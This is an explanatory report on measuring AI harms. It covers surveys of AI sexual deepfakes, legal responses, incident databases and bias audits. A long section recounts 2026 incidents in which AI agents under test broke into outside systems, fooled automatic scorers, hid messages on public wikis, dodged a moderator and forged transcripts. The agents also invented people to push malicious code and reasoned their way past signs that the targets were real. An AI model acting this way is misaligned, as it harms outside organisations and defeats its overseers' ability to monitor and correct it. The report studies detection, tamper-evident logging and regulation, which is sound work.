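An American survey found a rate nine times as high as UNICEF's. In *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026), 36.3% of 557 teenagers reported that someone had made such an image of them without their consent. Steel asked whether this had ever happened, while UNICEF asked about one year, but that probably explains only part of the difference. Steel recruited participants through a paid online panel. Of the 9,098 parents who saw the consent form, 967 agreed, and families with some experience of the problem may have been more willing to take part. More than a quarter of the teenagers who started the survey gave an age outside the 13–17 range for which the panel had selected them.

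The survey also found that 55.3% of the teenagers had used a "nudification" tool on a picture of themselves. An earlier analysis that Steel cites found that only 14.8% of young people had made ordinary sexual images of themselves. It would be surprising if AI versions were nearly four times as common. Steel calls the victimisation figures a lower bound because they leave out abuse by adults and sharing that victims don't know about. The questions do leave these out, but the sample could easily inflate the figures.

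Adults report much lower rates. In a study published in 2024, Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries, and 2.2% said they had been victims of deepfake pornography. Deepfake tools have become much easier to use since then, so that figure is probably out of date.

All these surveys miss victims who don't know they are victims. Researchers can get around this by asking people what they have done themselves. In Umbach's survey, 1.8% of respondents admitted making, sharing or threatening to share such images, or similar behaviour. But people have reasons to lie about this, and results depend heavily on the method. *Adolescents in the Dunkelfeld* cites surveys on child abuse images in general, in which 1.7% of German men admitted using them, while 13.5% of adults did so in an anonymous English-language survey.

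*Randomised response* makes it safer to admit something. Each person secretly flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission. If 4% of people have made such images, 52% will answer "yes": the 50% who got heads, plus 4% of the other half. The researcher subtracts 50 and doubles the result to recover the 4%. Because the coin adds noise, getting within one percentage point takes about 38,000 people, compared with about 1,500 for a direct question. If people follow the instructions, this could measure how common private generation is even when every image is on a private laptop.

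### Police seizures and the two-list method

Police who seize a computer may find images that its owner never showed anyone. But they normally need a reason to seize it, and that reason is often something the owner shared, as with Steven Anderegg's Instagram account. In February 2025 the European police agency Europol announced 25 arrests and 173 seized devices in an operation against AI-generated abuse images. The investigation began with a Danish man's website, where people paid to view the images he made. The number of seizures therefore depends on where police look and on which suspects have already left a trace.

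Statisticians can sometimes estimate a hidden population from two incomplete lists. Suppose a hotline has a list of 200 people who made illegal images, the police have a list of 150, and 30 people are on both. The hotline has found 30 of the 150 people known to the police, or 20%. If it has also found 20% of everyone else, its 200 cases are a fifth of the total:

200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

With an overlap this small, the true number could be anywhere from about 700 to 1,250, even if chance is the only source of error. The method also assumes that being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other. If the hotline passes its cases to the police, the overlap will be too large, and 60 shared names instead of 30 would lower the estimate to 500. If the two organisations search different parts of the internet, the overlap will be too small, and ten shared names would raise the estimate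 to 3,000.

The method cannot count people who make such images but never share them. Suppose 1,000 people have shared such images and another 9,000 have made them and shown nobody. If both lists contain only people who shared something, the formula gives an estimate of 1,000. It would give the same estimate if 90,000 people, or none, had kept their images private. A third list helps statisticians measure how the lists depend on each other, but it doesn't help them count people who have no chance of being on any list.

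A list that didn't depend on images being shared would give those people some chance of being found. For example, police could record how often they find such images on computers seized in fraud cases. But suspected fraudsters aren't typical of the population, and searching their computers for unrelated material would raise serious privacy problems.

### Whether unshared images are a matter for the law

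American courts give the home special protection. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not punish a man for possessing obscene films at home. It made an exception for child pornography in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), largely because possession supports a market that harms real children. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it struck down a ban on images that only appear to show children, because they can be made without involving any child.

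Congress responded in 2003 with a law against obscene images of minors, which applies even if the child doesn't exist. Prosecutors used it against Anderegg. The appeals court followed *Stanley* in ruling on his possession charge, but the charge of producing the images survived, so it may be legal to keep an image that was illegal to make.

US law treats a picture altered to show an identifiable child in a sexual act as child pornography. In 2011, a federal appeals court upheld a conviction for possessing pictures that combined girls' faces with adult bodies. For adults, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 covers publishing a sexual deepfake or threatening to publish one, but not making one in private.

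Britain goes further by making it a crime to possess a realistic fake photograph of child abuse, even if nobody else sees it and the child is invented. A 2025 law for England and Wales makes it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, whether or not the creator shares it. The UK has banned adapting AI models to produce child abuse images and distributing such models, and building one can bring up to five years in prison, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026).

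UNICEF wants every government to criminalise creating and possessing AI-generated sexual images of children. It argues that a child whose picture is used to make such an image is a direct victim, and that images of invented children increase demand for abuse material and make it harder for police to identify real victims. The law already accepts that people can be wronged without knowing it, as when a landlord secretly films a tenant in the shower and she never finds the camera. A private image can also leak, or its maker can later use it against the child. NCMEC has seen offenders create a fake explicit image of a child who refused to send a real one, then use it for blackmail.

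Opponents reply that an image that shows no real person and is seen only by its maker is very close to a private thought. In 2002 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that such images might encourage abuse, because it found the link too indirect. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because police could find most cases only by searching the computers of people they had no reason to suspect. A broad ban could also catch many teenagers. The most common activity in Steel's survey was making images of oneself, and US law has no exception for consensual images between teenagers, so prosecutors decide whether to charge them.

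The case for a ban is much stronger when the image shows a real person, because the image uses that person's body or face without consent. When the person is invented, the case depends on claims about demand that are hard to test. One part of that case has become stronger since 2002, because AI images now look real enough for investigators to waste time searching for a child who doesn't exist.

A ban on possessing the images mostly gives police another charge after they have searched a computer for some other reason. It doesn't help anyone find the images. Bans on tools may help more with detection, because someone usually has to publish or pass on an adapted model before others can use it, and that leaves a trace outside the home.

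### What a count of news stories measures

Databases of AI incidents cover many more kinds of harm, but they rely mainly on news reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database had grown to 1,460 incidents. A similar monitor run by the OECD listed 9,218.

Mengesha and colleagues describe the steps between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record that survives, and pass it to someone who reports it. The report then has to be picked up by the database and judged to fit its definition. An unshared image on a private laptop fails at the first step, detection. If half of the remaining cases got through each of the six steps, fewer than 2% of all cases would reach the database.

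The number of entries also rises when people use AI more, even if the AI is getting safer. US regulators recorded 537 crashes involving self-driving cars in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Over the same period, the estimated distance these cars drove rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.5. Mengesha and colleagues therefore try to estimate both the harm and the number of opportunities for it, and don't report a trend if either estimate is too uncertain.

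Researchers could not classify the trend in AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies. In one industry dataset, data breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300 in a year, but breaches at companies known to be large fell from 117 to 50, probably because different organisations contributed data in the two years. No source separated attacks that used AI from those that didn't, and nobody knew how many attacks had failed.

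Deepfake investment scams were also unclassifiable. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but only 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, and victims may not know whether a scammer used it. Older surveys suggest that only 4.8% of fraud victims complain to a government body or consumer organisation. If that share had risen to 7.3%, complaints would have gone up by about half even if the number of victims had stayed the same. The AI Incident Database could not settle the question, because its entries for 2025 implied from 23 to 970,166 victims. The range is so wide because some entries describe one person and others a wave of scams.

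The database had two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025 about conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. Using figures published by OpenAI, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that there were 2.4 million such conversations in the US in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The estimate assumes that people use other chatbots as they use ChatGPT and that those chatbots respond similarly, so it could be far off, but it would have to be too high by a factor of hundreds of thousands to match the database. The news mostly covers the rare conversations that end in a death or a lawsuit.

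Companies' own disclosures add little to what news coverage reveals about AI harms. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,001 incidents and compared 1,901 of them with reports the companies involved filed with the US financial regulator. In half of these cases, the company did not mention that type of risk either before the incident or in its next regular report. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the specific incidents.

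The gaps were largest for harms spread across society, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. The filings covered the type of risk in only 2% of these cases, compared with 67% of cases where a system failed or someone attacked it. For example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, but Google's parent company disclosed no matching risk. This isn't necessarily illegal, since companies only have to disclose what matters to investors. Disclosure has improved, and the share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

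Allmendinger and colleagues could compare filings only with incidents that somebody, usually a journalist, had already reported. The 2% figure therefore shows how rarely companies report harms that are already public. It is unknown how often they report harms that the press has missed. The sample also leaves out companies that did not file with the regulator, including OpenAI, and five large companies account for 76% of it.

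### Harms that appear only in aggregate

Some victims of AI harms know what happened to them but can't tell that it was wrong. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. Each person knows that the bank refused the loan, but the refusal looks the same as a justified one.

Comparing many decisions can reveal bias. Suppose an AI system screens job applications from 1,000 people in each of two equally qualified groups, and passes 30% of the first group and 22% of the second. If the system treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 times. With only 50 applicants in each group, chance would often produce an eight-point gap. A small employer could therefore use a biased system for years without enough data to notice. The company that sells the system to hundreds of employers could see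 the bias in a day if it combined their records.

Real groups are seldom known to be equally qualified, so a good audit also needs data on what happened to people afterwards. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues used such data to audit software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The software predicted how much a patient would cost, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Correcting the bias would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers could detect the bias because they had the patients' scores, medical records and race, whereas no patient could have discovered it from their own score.

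Outsiders without an employer's records can send a system pairs of applications that are identical except for the name. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tried this in 2024 with language models that ranked CVs, and the models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests. This kind of audit needs only black-box access, and differences in qualifications can't explain the results. But the applicants are invented, so the audit can't show how many real people missed out on a job. Counting them requires the employer's records, and many employers don't collect data on race, often for good privacy reasons.

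Even with complete records, an audit can show how many people were harmed but not which ones. In the hiring example, 80 more applicants from the second group would have passed at the first group's rate. The system rejected 780 applicants from the second group, and comparing the pass rates can't identify which 80 of them would have passed.

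## How the agent incidents of 2026 were discovered

A break-in at a company has a victim, a date and usually a log, so it should be among the easiest AI harms to discover. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI were training or testing took harmful action against outside organisations without being asked to. UK AISI noticed after three days. Anthropic took about seven months to find its earliest incident, and the public learned of two of OpenAI's incidents from outside researchers.

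| Incident | Date of the acts | First notice | Link to the agents | Who made the link | From which traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads to RubyGems | 5 May to 18 June, mostly 11–12 May | 12 May, RubyGems staff | 11 September | Outside researchers | Public packages |
| Edits to public wikis | 11 May to 2 July | 2 June, a wiki moderator | 4 September | Outside researchers, though OpenAI reportedly knew earlier | Posts and edit histories |
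| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July, Hugging Face | 20 July | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's help | Stolen credentials, a server name, a storage account |
| UK AISI's cybersecurity test | 25–28 July | 28 July, AISI's security team | 28 July | AISI | Network traffic, then transcripts |
| Three Anthropic incidents | From April | July, Anthropic | 24 July | Anthropic | Transcripts of past tests |
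| Fourth Anthropic incident | January | August, Anthropic | August | Anthropic | Transcripts gathered for METR |

### RubyGems

RubyGems distributes *packages*, bundles of ready-made code for the Ruby programming language. It received more than 2,000 uploads in two days, which its staff were almost certain to notice. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, reports that RubyGems closed new registrations on 12 May, removed more than 500 malicious packages the next day and reopened on 16 May. Security companies studied the packages but could not work out their purpose. The code was collecting public pages, such as meeting calendars, from the websites of London councils.

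Within days there was a detailed public record of the uploads, but nobody outside OpenAI could say who was behind them. Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) attributed them to OpenAI agents in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, using the public packages and without access to OpenAI's records. Hundreds of the package names contain "oai", 15 packages list "oai" as their author, and one gives a contact address that begins with "openai". An AI-text detector rated a sample of the packages as entirely AI-generated.

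Each of these clues is weak. Anyone can put "oai" in a name, including someone who wants to blame OpenAI, and many people use AI to write malware. The better evidence was an overlap with agents that had been posting on public wikis and that OpenAI had acknowledged as its own a few days earlier. Constantin reports that the two sets of agents had targeted 49 of the same files. The programmer Simon Willison also found the overlap the most convincing evidence (Willison, 2026, a blog post with the same title as the researchers' report).

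OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents were involved and calls their tasks benign, according to Constantin. RubyGems says it can't tell who wrote the packages. The task may well have been benign, but Kitts and colleagues found that the agents also tried to steal RubyGems users' API keys through a previously unknown flaw, which RubyGems repaired more than two months later. The packages show the attempt but not whether it worked, and OpenAI has any record of the agents' reasoning.

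Willison sees two possible explanations for why OpenAI didn't tell RubyGems sooner. Either the company couldn't find the attack in its own logs, even after two similar incidents, or it had found the attack and kept quiet. A legal duty to report incidents would help only in the second case.

### The public wikis

After the Hugging Face attack, Kitts, Larsen, Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd found the wiki posts by searching the internet for traces of other AI agents. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that they asked the open-weight model Kimi K3 what kinds of website such agents might be able to write on, and its suggestions included old wikis.

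One of these was DSEWiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there. The agents had been leaving each other answers to research tasks, apparently because each had limited time.

A moderator had noticed the posts on 2 June and deleted them as spam, a reasonable assumption given thousands of links on a dormant website. When more deletions followed later that month, the agents worked out that the moderator was going through the pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. The researchers could still read the deleted pages because the wiki's edit history had kept them.

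Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst in early July. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down, but their tasks may have ended. Reuters, which Willison quotes, reported that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki posts for weeks before the researchers published, and that legal advisers and others resisted attempts to widen the company's investigation. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged an investigation.

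On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used wikis as message boards and said such incidents called for more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). SiliconANGLE reports that the company also promised to publish a framework for reporting similar behaviour.

### Hugging Face and the alerts before it

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The security alert followed on 27 June. On 4 July the agents used the software repository that hosted the board so heavily that it went offline. Responders investigated the next day, found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control, and shut the repository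 down. They fixed the weaknesses they had found and the tests resumed on 7 July, but a day later the agents had a new board.

The responders apparently saw a series of server problems and dealt with each one. Nobody with the authority to stop the tests permanently seems to have connected the alerts.

Hugging Face already suspected an AI agent when it announced the break-in on 16 July, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data.

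OpenAI's response began with an alert on 19 July about a different attack. Agents had broken into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which the company says played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July the two companies compared their evidence. Besides the matching credentials, both had found the same outside storage account, and Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the name of one of OpenAI's servers. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no alert on 19 July. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the server name to OpenAI, but that would probably have taken longer.

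Others learned of their involvement even later. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the agents had broken into accounts on four services, which OpenAI did not name but said it would notify. One company, Modal Labs, came forward on its own. According to OpenAI's report, the agents had broken into a Modal customer's application but had not compromised Modal's platform.

### What METR and Redwood could check

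OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work at its offices for a total of six days between late July and mid-August. They had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they worked together on ways to fool the automatic scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face could not have learned this from its own log, because the agents did their planning on OpenAI's systems.

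The investigation focused on 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier incidents in training and the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, though METR says it noted every removal that mattered to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again when making some of its editing decisions.

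METR also had to rely on OpenAI for the evidence. OpenAI first gave it about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI added a larger set of every transcript that matched a simple search for use of the board.

To check how much was still missing, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. A sample of 100 can't establish much more than that, because even if METR had found every author, by the rule of three up to about 3% of messages could have come from agents whose transcripts it lacked. That would be roughly 1,900 of the board's 63,000 ordinary messages. Most transcripts were also missing small pieces, often because an agent's computing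 environment had restarted.

The biggest limitation was the amount of text. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for three people to read, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. One of these agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

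They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face with an innocent-sounding description, and the summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. METR didn't catch the model lying but isn't confident it would have noticed a lie.

The false entries are a further problem. METR's estimate of 7% amounts to about 90 transcripts, and the forgeries it found were small trials that were easy to spot. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that the agents tried to tamper with their records, but it found no attempt that affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if those logs differ from the transcripts METR read, or if OpenAI does not count small trials.

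The message board may also have been altered before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, since agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it by 19 July. METR saw agents try and fail to edit or delete messages. It thinks major changes are unlikely but can't rule them out, and it had no transcripts from 19 July to check.

### Incidents found in the testers' own records

UK AISI's general security monitoring detected the data transfers of 28 July because they went through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped all the runs within an hour. By then, agents had been acting against real people and organisations for up to three days. AISI acknowledges that monitoring designed to watch the test live could have caught the agents sooner.

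Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. In the most serious case, it tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press for the code's approval. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The project's maintainer still recognised the danger from the public evidence and refused the code, but presumably could not have known that it came from a government test. UK AISI is now checking its past tests for similar behaviour.

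Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing the records of 141,006 past test runs, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It began the review two days after OpenAI's announcement and within a day had identified three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The instructions said the tests had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

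Anthropic managed to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In the most serious case, Claude had got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published a malicious package on PyPI, a public repository for Python packages. PyPI's automatic security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. The removal did not reveal to anyone that Claude had written the package.

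The July review used an AI agent to search the transcripts and missed some transcripts it should have covered. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million with possible signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. According to a later assessment by Anthropic, this scan found all four known incidents and no others as serious.

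That is encouraging, but four cases are a small test. A scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. This scan's designers also knew what the four incidents looked like.

Anthropic also had to revise its explanation of why Claude attacked real systems. In July it wrote that Claude had believed the systems were part of a simulation, which matched Claude's reasoning. The company then reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger hints that the targets were real, and the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards the conclusion that let the model continue. New monitors that read a model's reasoning missed this incident in Anthropic's tests because they also accepted that reasoning as correct.

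### Logs that expose later changes

The first defence against false records is a separate logging system that the agent can't write to. But agents have broken into systems that their developers thought were out of reach, so it helps if a log also shows when someone has changed it.

A *hash* is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The same data always produces the same hash, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same hash. Widely used hashes are 64 characters long, but the invented hashes in this example have four.

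| Entry | What the log records | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, agent opens the customer file | none | 7a1c |
| 2 | 09:05, agent deletes 200 rows | 7a1c | e93f |
| 3 | 09:10, agent reports that it removed duplicates | e93f | 24b8 |

The logging system calculates a hash, 7a1c, from the text of entry 1. It adds that hash to entry 2 and calculates e93f from the two together. It does the same for entry 3, so the final hash, 24b8, depends on all three entries. The system then sends 24b8 to someone outside the company, such as an auditor.

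Suppose the agent later gets into the log and changes "200 rows" to "20 rows". The hash of entry 2 is now 51d0, but entry 3 still contains e93f, so anyone who checks the chain will see the mismatch. The agent can cover this up by putting 51d0 into entry 3, but that changes the final hash to 8b66. The log is now consistent, but the auditor has the original final hash, 24b8, and can tell that the log has changed. If the agent instead leaves entry 2 alone and deletes entry 3, the log will end in e93f, which doesn't match the auditor's hash either.

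Without the outside copy, an agent that controls the whole log can rewrite all of it. The copy protects only entries made before the auditor received it, so if the company sends a hash every hour, an intruder has up to an hour to alter recent entries. In practice, the hash of a long log reveals nothing about its contents, so a company can send one without giving away secrets.

Hashes also protect against changes by the company. METR had to accept OpenAI's assurance that nobody had removed anything from the transcripts. If METR had received hashes covering all the transcripts during the July tests, it could have checked that itself.

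A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the log since the auditor received it, but not that the entries were true. If the agent deleted 2,000 rows and manipulated the logging system to record only 200, the hash would still match.

The forgeries METR found were already false when they entered the transcripts, and METR saw no case in which an agent successfully changed an existing entry. Hash chains would not have exposed any of the 90 or so forged transcripts. They could have shown whether agents altered the message board before OpenAI copied it, if someone outside the system had received hashes as the board grew.

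To catch an entry that was false from the start, an investigator needs a record from another source. If the two records conflict, at least one is wrong. In the example, the database could keep its own count of deleted rows. During the July attack, Hugging Face's servers recorded what reached them, regardless of what the agents' transcripts contained.

### What the known cases leave out

All of these agents had contact with outsiders or left files on systems that other people could examine. People found them largely for that reason, so these incidents don't show that most misbehaving agents do either of these things.

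One discovery also led to others. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic's review, and Anthropic found its fourth incident while preparing for METR's investigation. The Hugging Face attack also prompted outside researchers to look for agents online, which led them to the wikis and then to RubyGems. The earliest incident dates from January, but when sorted by date of discovery, the incidents look like a sudden wave that began in July, partly because people were searching more. A developer that has reported no incidents may have had none, or may not have looked for them.

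Many of the agents caught so far made little effort to hide from humans. Some put their developer's initials in package names. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automatic graders. The agent in UK AISI's test did try to deceive people and cover up what it had done, but its network traffic revealed its actions. Agents that hid better would be less likely to be discovered, so the known cases probably make attribution look easier than it is.

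After the July attack, OpenAI reviewed millions of its models' past training and test runs and found misbehaviour that had never left the company. In one run, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software copied the original instead, and the training process rewarded it for doing so. OpenAI found that this sort of cheating had become more common during the training that produced the models behind the attack. Nobody outside the company could have discovered this, and OpenAI looked closely only after its agents had broken into another company.

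Public incidents are a poor basis for estimating the number of internal ones. Suppose a company has had 20 incidents that affected outsiders, each with a 50% chance of discovery, and 20 purely internal ones, each with a 2% chance. The public would hear of about ten incidents, and there is a two-in-three chance that none of them would be internal. A company with no internal incidents could easily have the same public record.

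The two-list method doesn't solve this problem. Anthropic's July search found three incidents, and its later scan found four, including those three. The formula gives 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which suggests that no incidents are missing. But the later scan was a response to the earlier search, and both looked for signs that a model had reached the internet. An incident without such signs had almost no chance of appearing on either list.

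The known cases set a minimum for the number of incidents and show that victims can't be relied on to notice. Anthropic's large scan is reasonable evidence that the company has few undiscovered break-ins of the same kind. It is much weaker evidence about whether an agent, for example, deliberately did poor work on a research project without contacting the internet.

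## Laws that require records, reports and inspection

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily searched their old test records, and both found misbehaviour that nobody had noticed. A law can make such searches compulsory. It can also require companies to make records, keep them for a set time, report certain events or let inspectors in. A logging duty addresses missing records, and a reporting duty gives companies a reason to read the records they have. A law can also decide which side loses when the evidence is unclear, though it cannot make an ambiguous record clear.

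### The European rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains detailed logging duties, but they don't apply yet. The legal technology publication ComplexDiscovery lists three. *High-risk* AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must automatically record events throughout their working lives. The company that supplies the system must keep the logs, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, must keep them for at least six months. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed all three duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

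Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 either way. A company could sell private employers a hiring tool in November 2027, leave it largely unchanged, and never have to add a log.

These logs would mainly help expose biased decisions. They would do little about the six harms in the taxonomy, because an image generator or a programming agent is not normally a high-risk system.

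Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains why the scope of this duty is uncertain. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" here seems to mean physical objects, so the Act, read literally, did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack.

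The European Commission reads the duty more broadly. Its guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches and give as one example a model copying its own parameters out of a secure system, so the model can be the attacker as well as the target. OpenAI has signed a voluntary code with similar wording, but neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the Commission's AI Office. It did not report the RubyGems attack, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

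It is also unclear whether the duty covers models that a company uses only internally, like the one that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. LawAI argues that the attack fell under the Act because it also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July. A company would have a stronger argument for not reporting an incident that involved only its internal models. It might also cite the Act's exemption for AI developed and used solely for scientific research, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

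The 2026 regulation lets AI Office officials enter the business premises of companies the office supervises directly, copy records, question staff and order the companies to keep data. A company that refuses an inspection can owe up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses. For a company with annual turnover of €10 billion, that is up to about €1.4 million a day. But officials can enter only premises inside the EU, so they may have to inspect a developer's main research systems remotely. An order to keep data also can't preserve anything the company has already deleted. The AI Office has five years to penalise a violation, but deployers need to keep logs for only six months.

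Two new bans took effect on 2 December 2026. Companies may not market AI systems intended to make sexual images of children, or of identifiable adults without their consent. They also may not market a system that can foreseeably be made to produce such images if it lacks reasonable safeguards. Regulators can act against private generation without finding any of the images, because they can test the product itself.

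The bans do much less about open-weight models. Safeguards have to withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification", so a developer is probably not responsible for what an image generator produces after someone retrains it at home. The regulation also forbids deployers to use AI for this purpose, but the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. That leaves private users to national criminal law, and the police still have to find the computer they used.

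Another duty, to mark AI output, creates a trace directly. According to the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, image and text generators on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking their output in a form that software can read. The mark helps people recognise a published deepfake, at least until someone removes it.

### California, New York and Illinois

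California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents since January 2026. LawAI finds the law's definition of an incident too narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Another category requires at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The last category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

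The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. Some agents forged parts of their transcripts, so OpenAI could in principle have had to report deception, but only if it decided that the forgeries showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Deception is also the only reporting category that could cover sandbagging or covert reasoning, and reporting it depends on the developer discovering the deception and judging it serious.

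Even when an incident must be reported, the report contains little information. The developer has to give the date, the reason the law covers the incident, whether the company was using the model internally, and a "short and plain" description. SB 53 doesn't let the state's emergency office, which receives the reports, order a technical investigation. Large developers also send the office quarterly summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, so a developer that assesses these risks less has less to disclose.

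New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A short deadline is useful once a company knows what has happened, but a deadline that starts when the company learns of an incident does not shorten the time it takes to find one. Anthropic took about seven months to find its earliest incident.

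From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The law firm Akerman describes the approach as disclosure plus audits by private experts, which avoids relying on expertise the state may not have. The auditors check whether a company follows its own policies, so they can find out whether it properly ran any sandbagging tests those policies require. But a company whose policies don't mention sandbagging can pass the audit without looking for it.

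LaRoche points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the three states require reports but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence a company must keep. This could weaken the Illinois audits in particular. If a company deletes a type of log after 30 days, an auditor who comes once a year can examine only about 8% of that year's entries.

The following table compares the laws with the taxonomy of harms.

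| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Harms it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| EU logging duties | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | None of the six directly; mainly faulty or biased decisions |
| EU incident reports | In force | Attacks on third parties, with doubts about internal models |
| EU bans on sexual image generators | In force | Private generation and published deepfakes, through the tool |
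| EU marking of AI output | In force | Published deepfakes |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Attacks on third parties that cause great harm; sandbagging and covert reasoning only if the developer discovers them and judges them serious |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | Attacks on third parties that are serious enough to count |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Starts in January 2027, audits in 2028 | Sandbagging and covert reasoning, if the company's own policies cover them |

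None of these laws makes offline use of open weights visible, because no company is involved. The laws also don't require developers to keep a model's reasoning readable. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo think that monitoring this reasoning could become increasingly important for public safety as AI takes on higher-stakes work.

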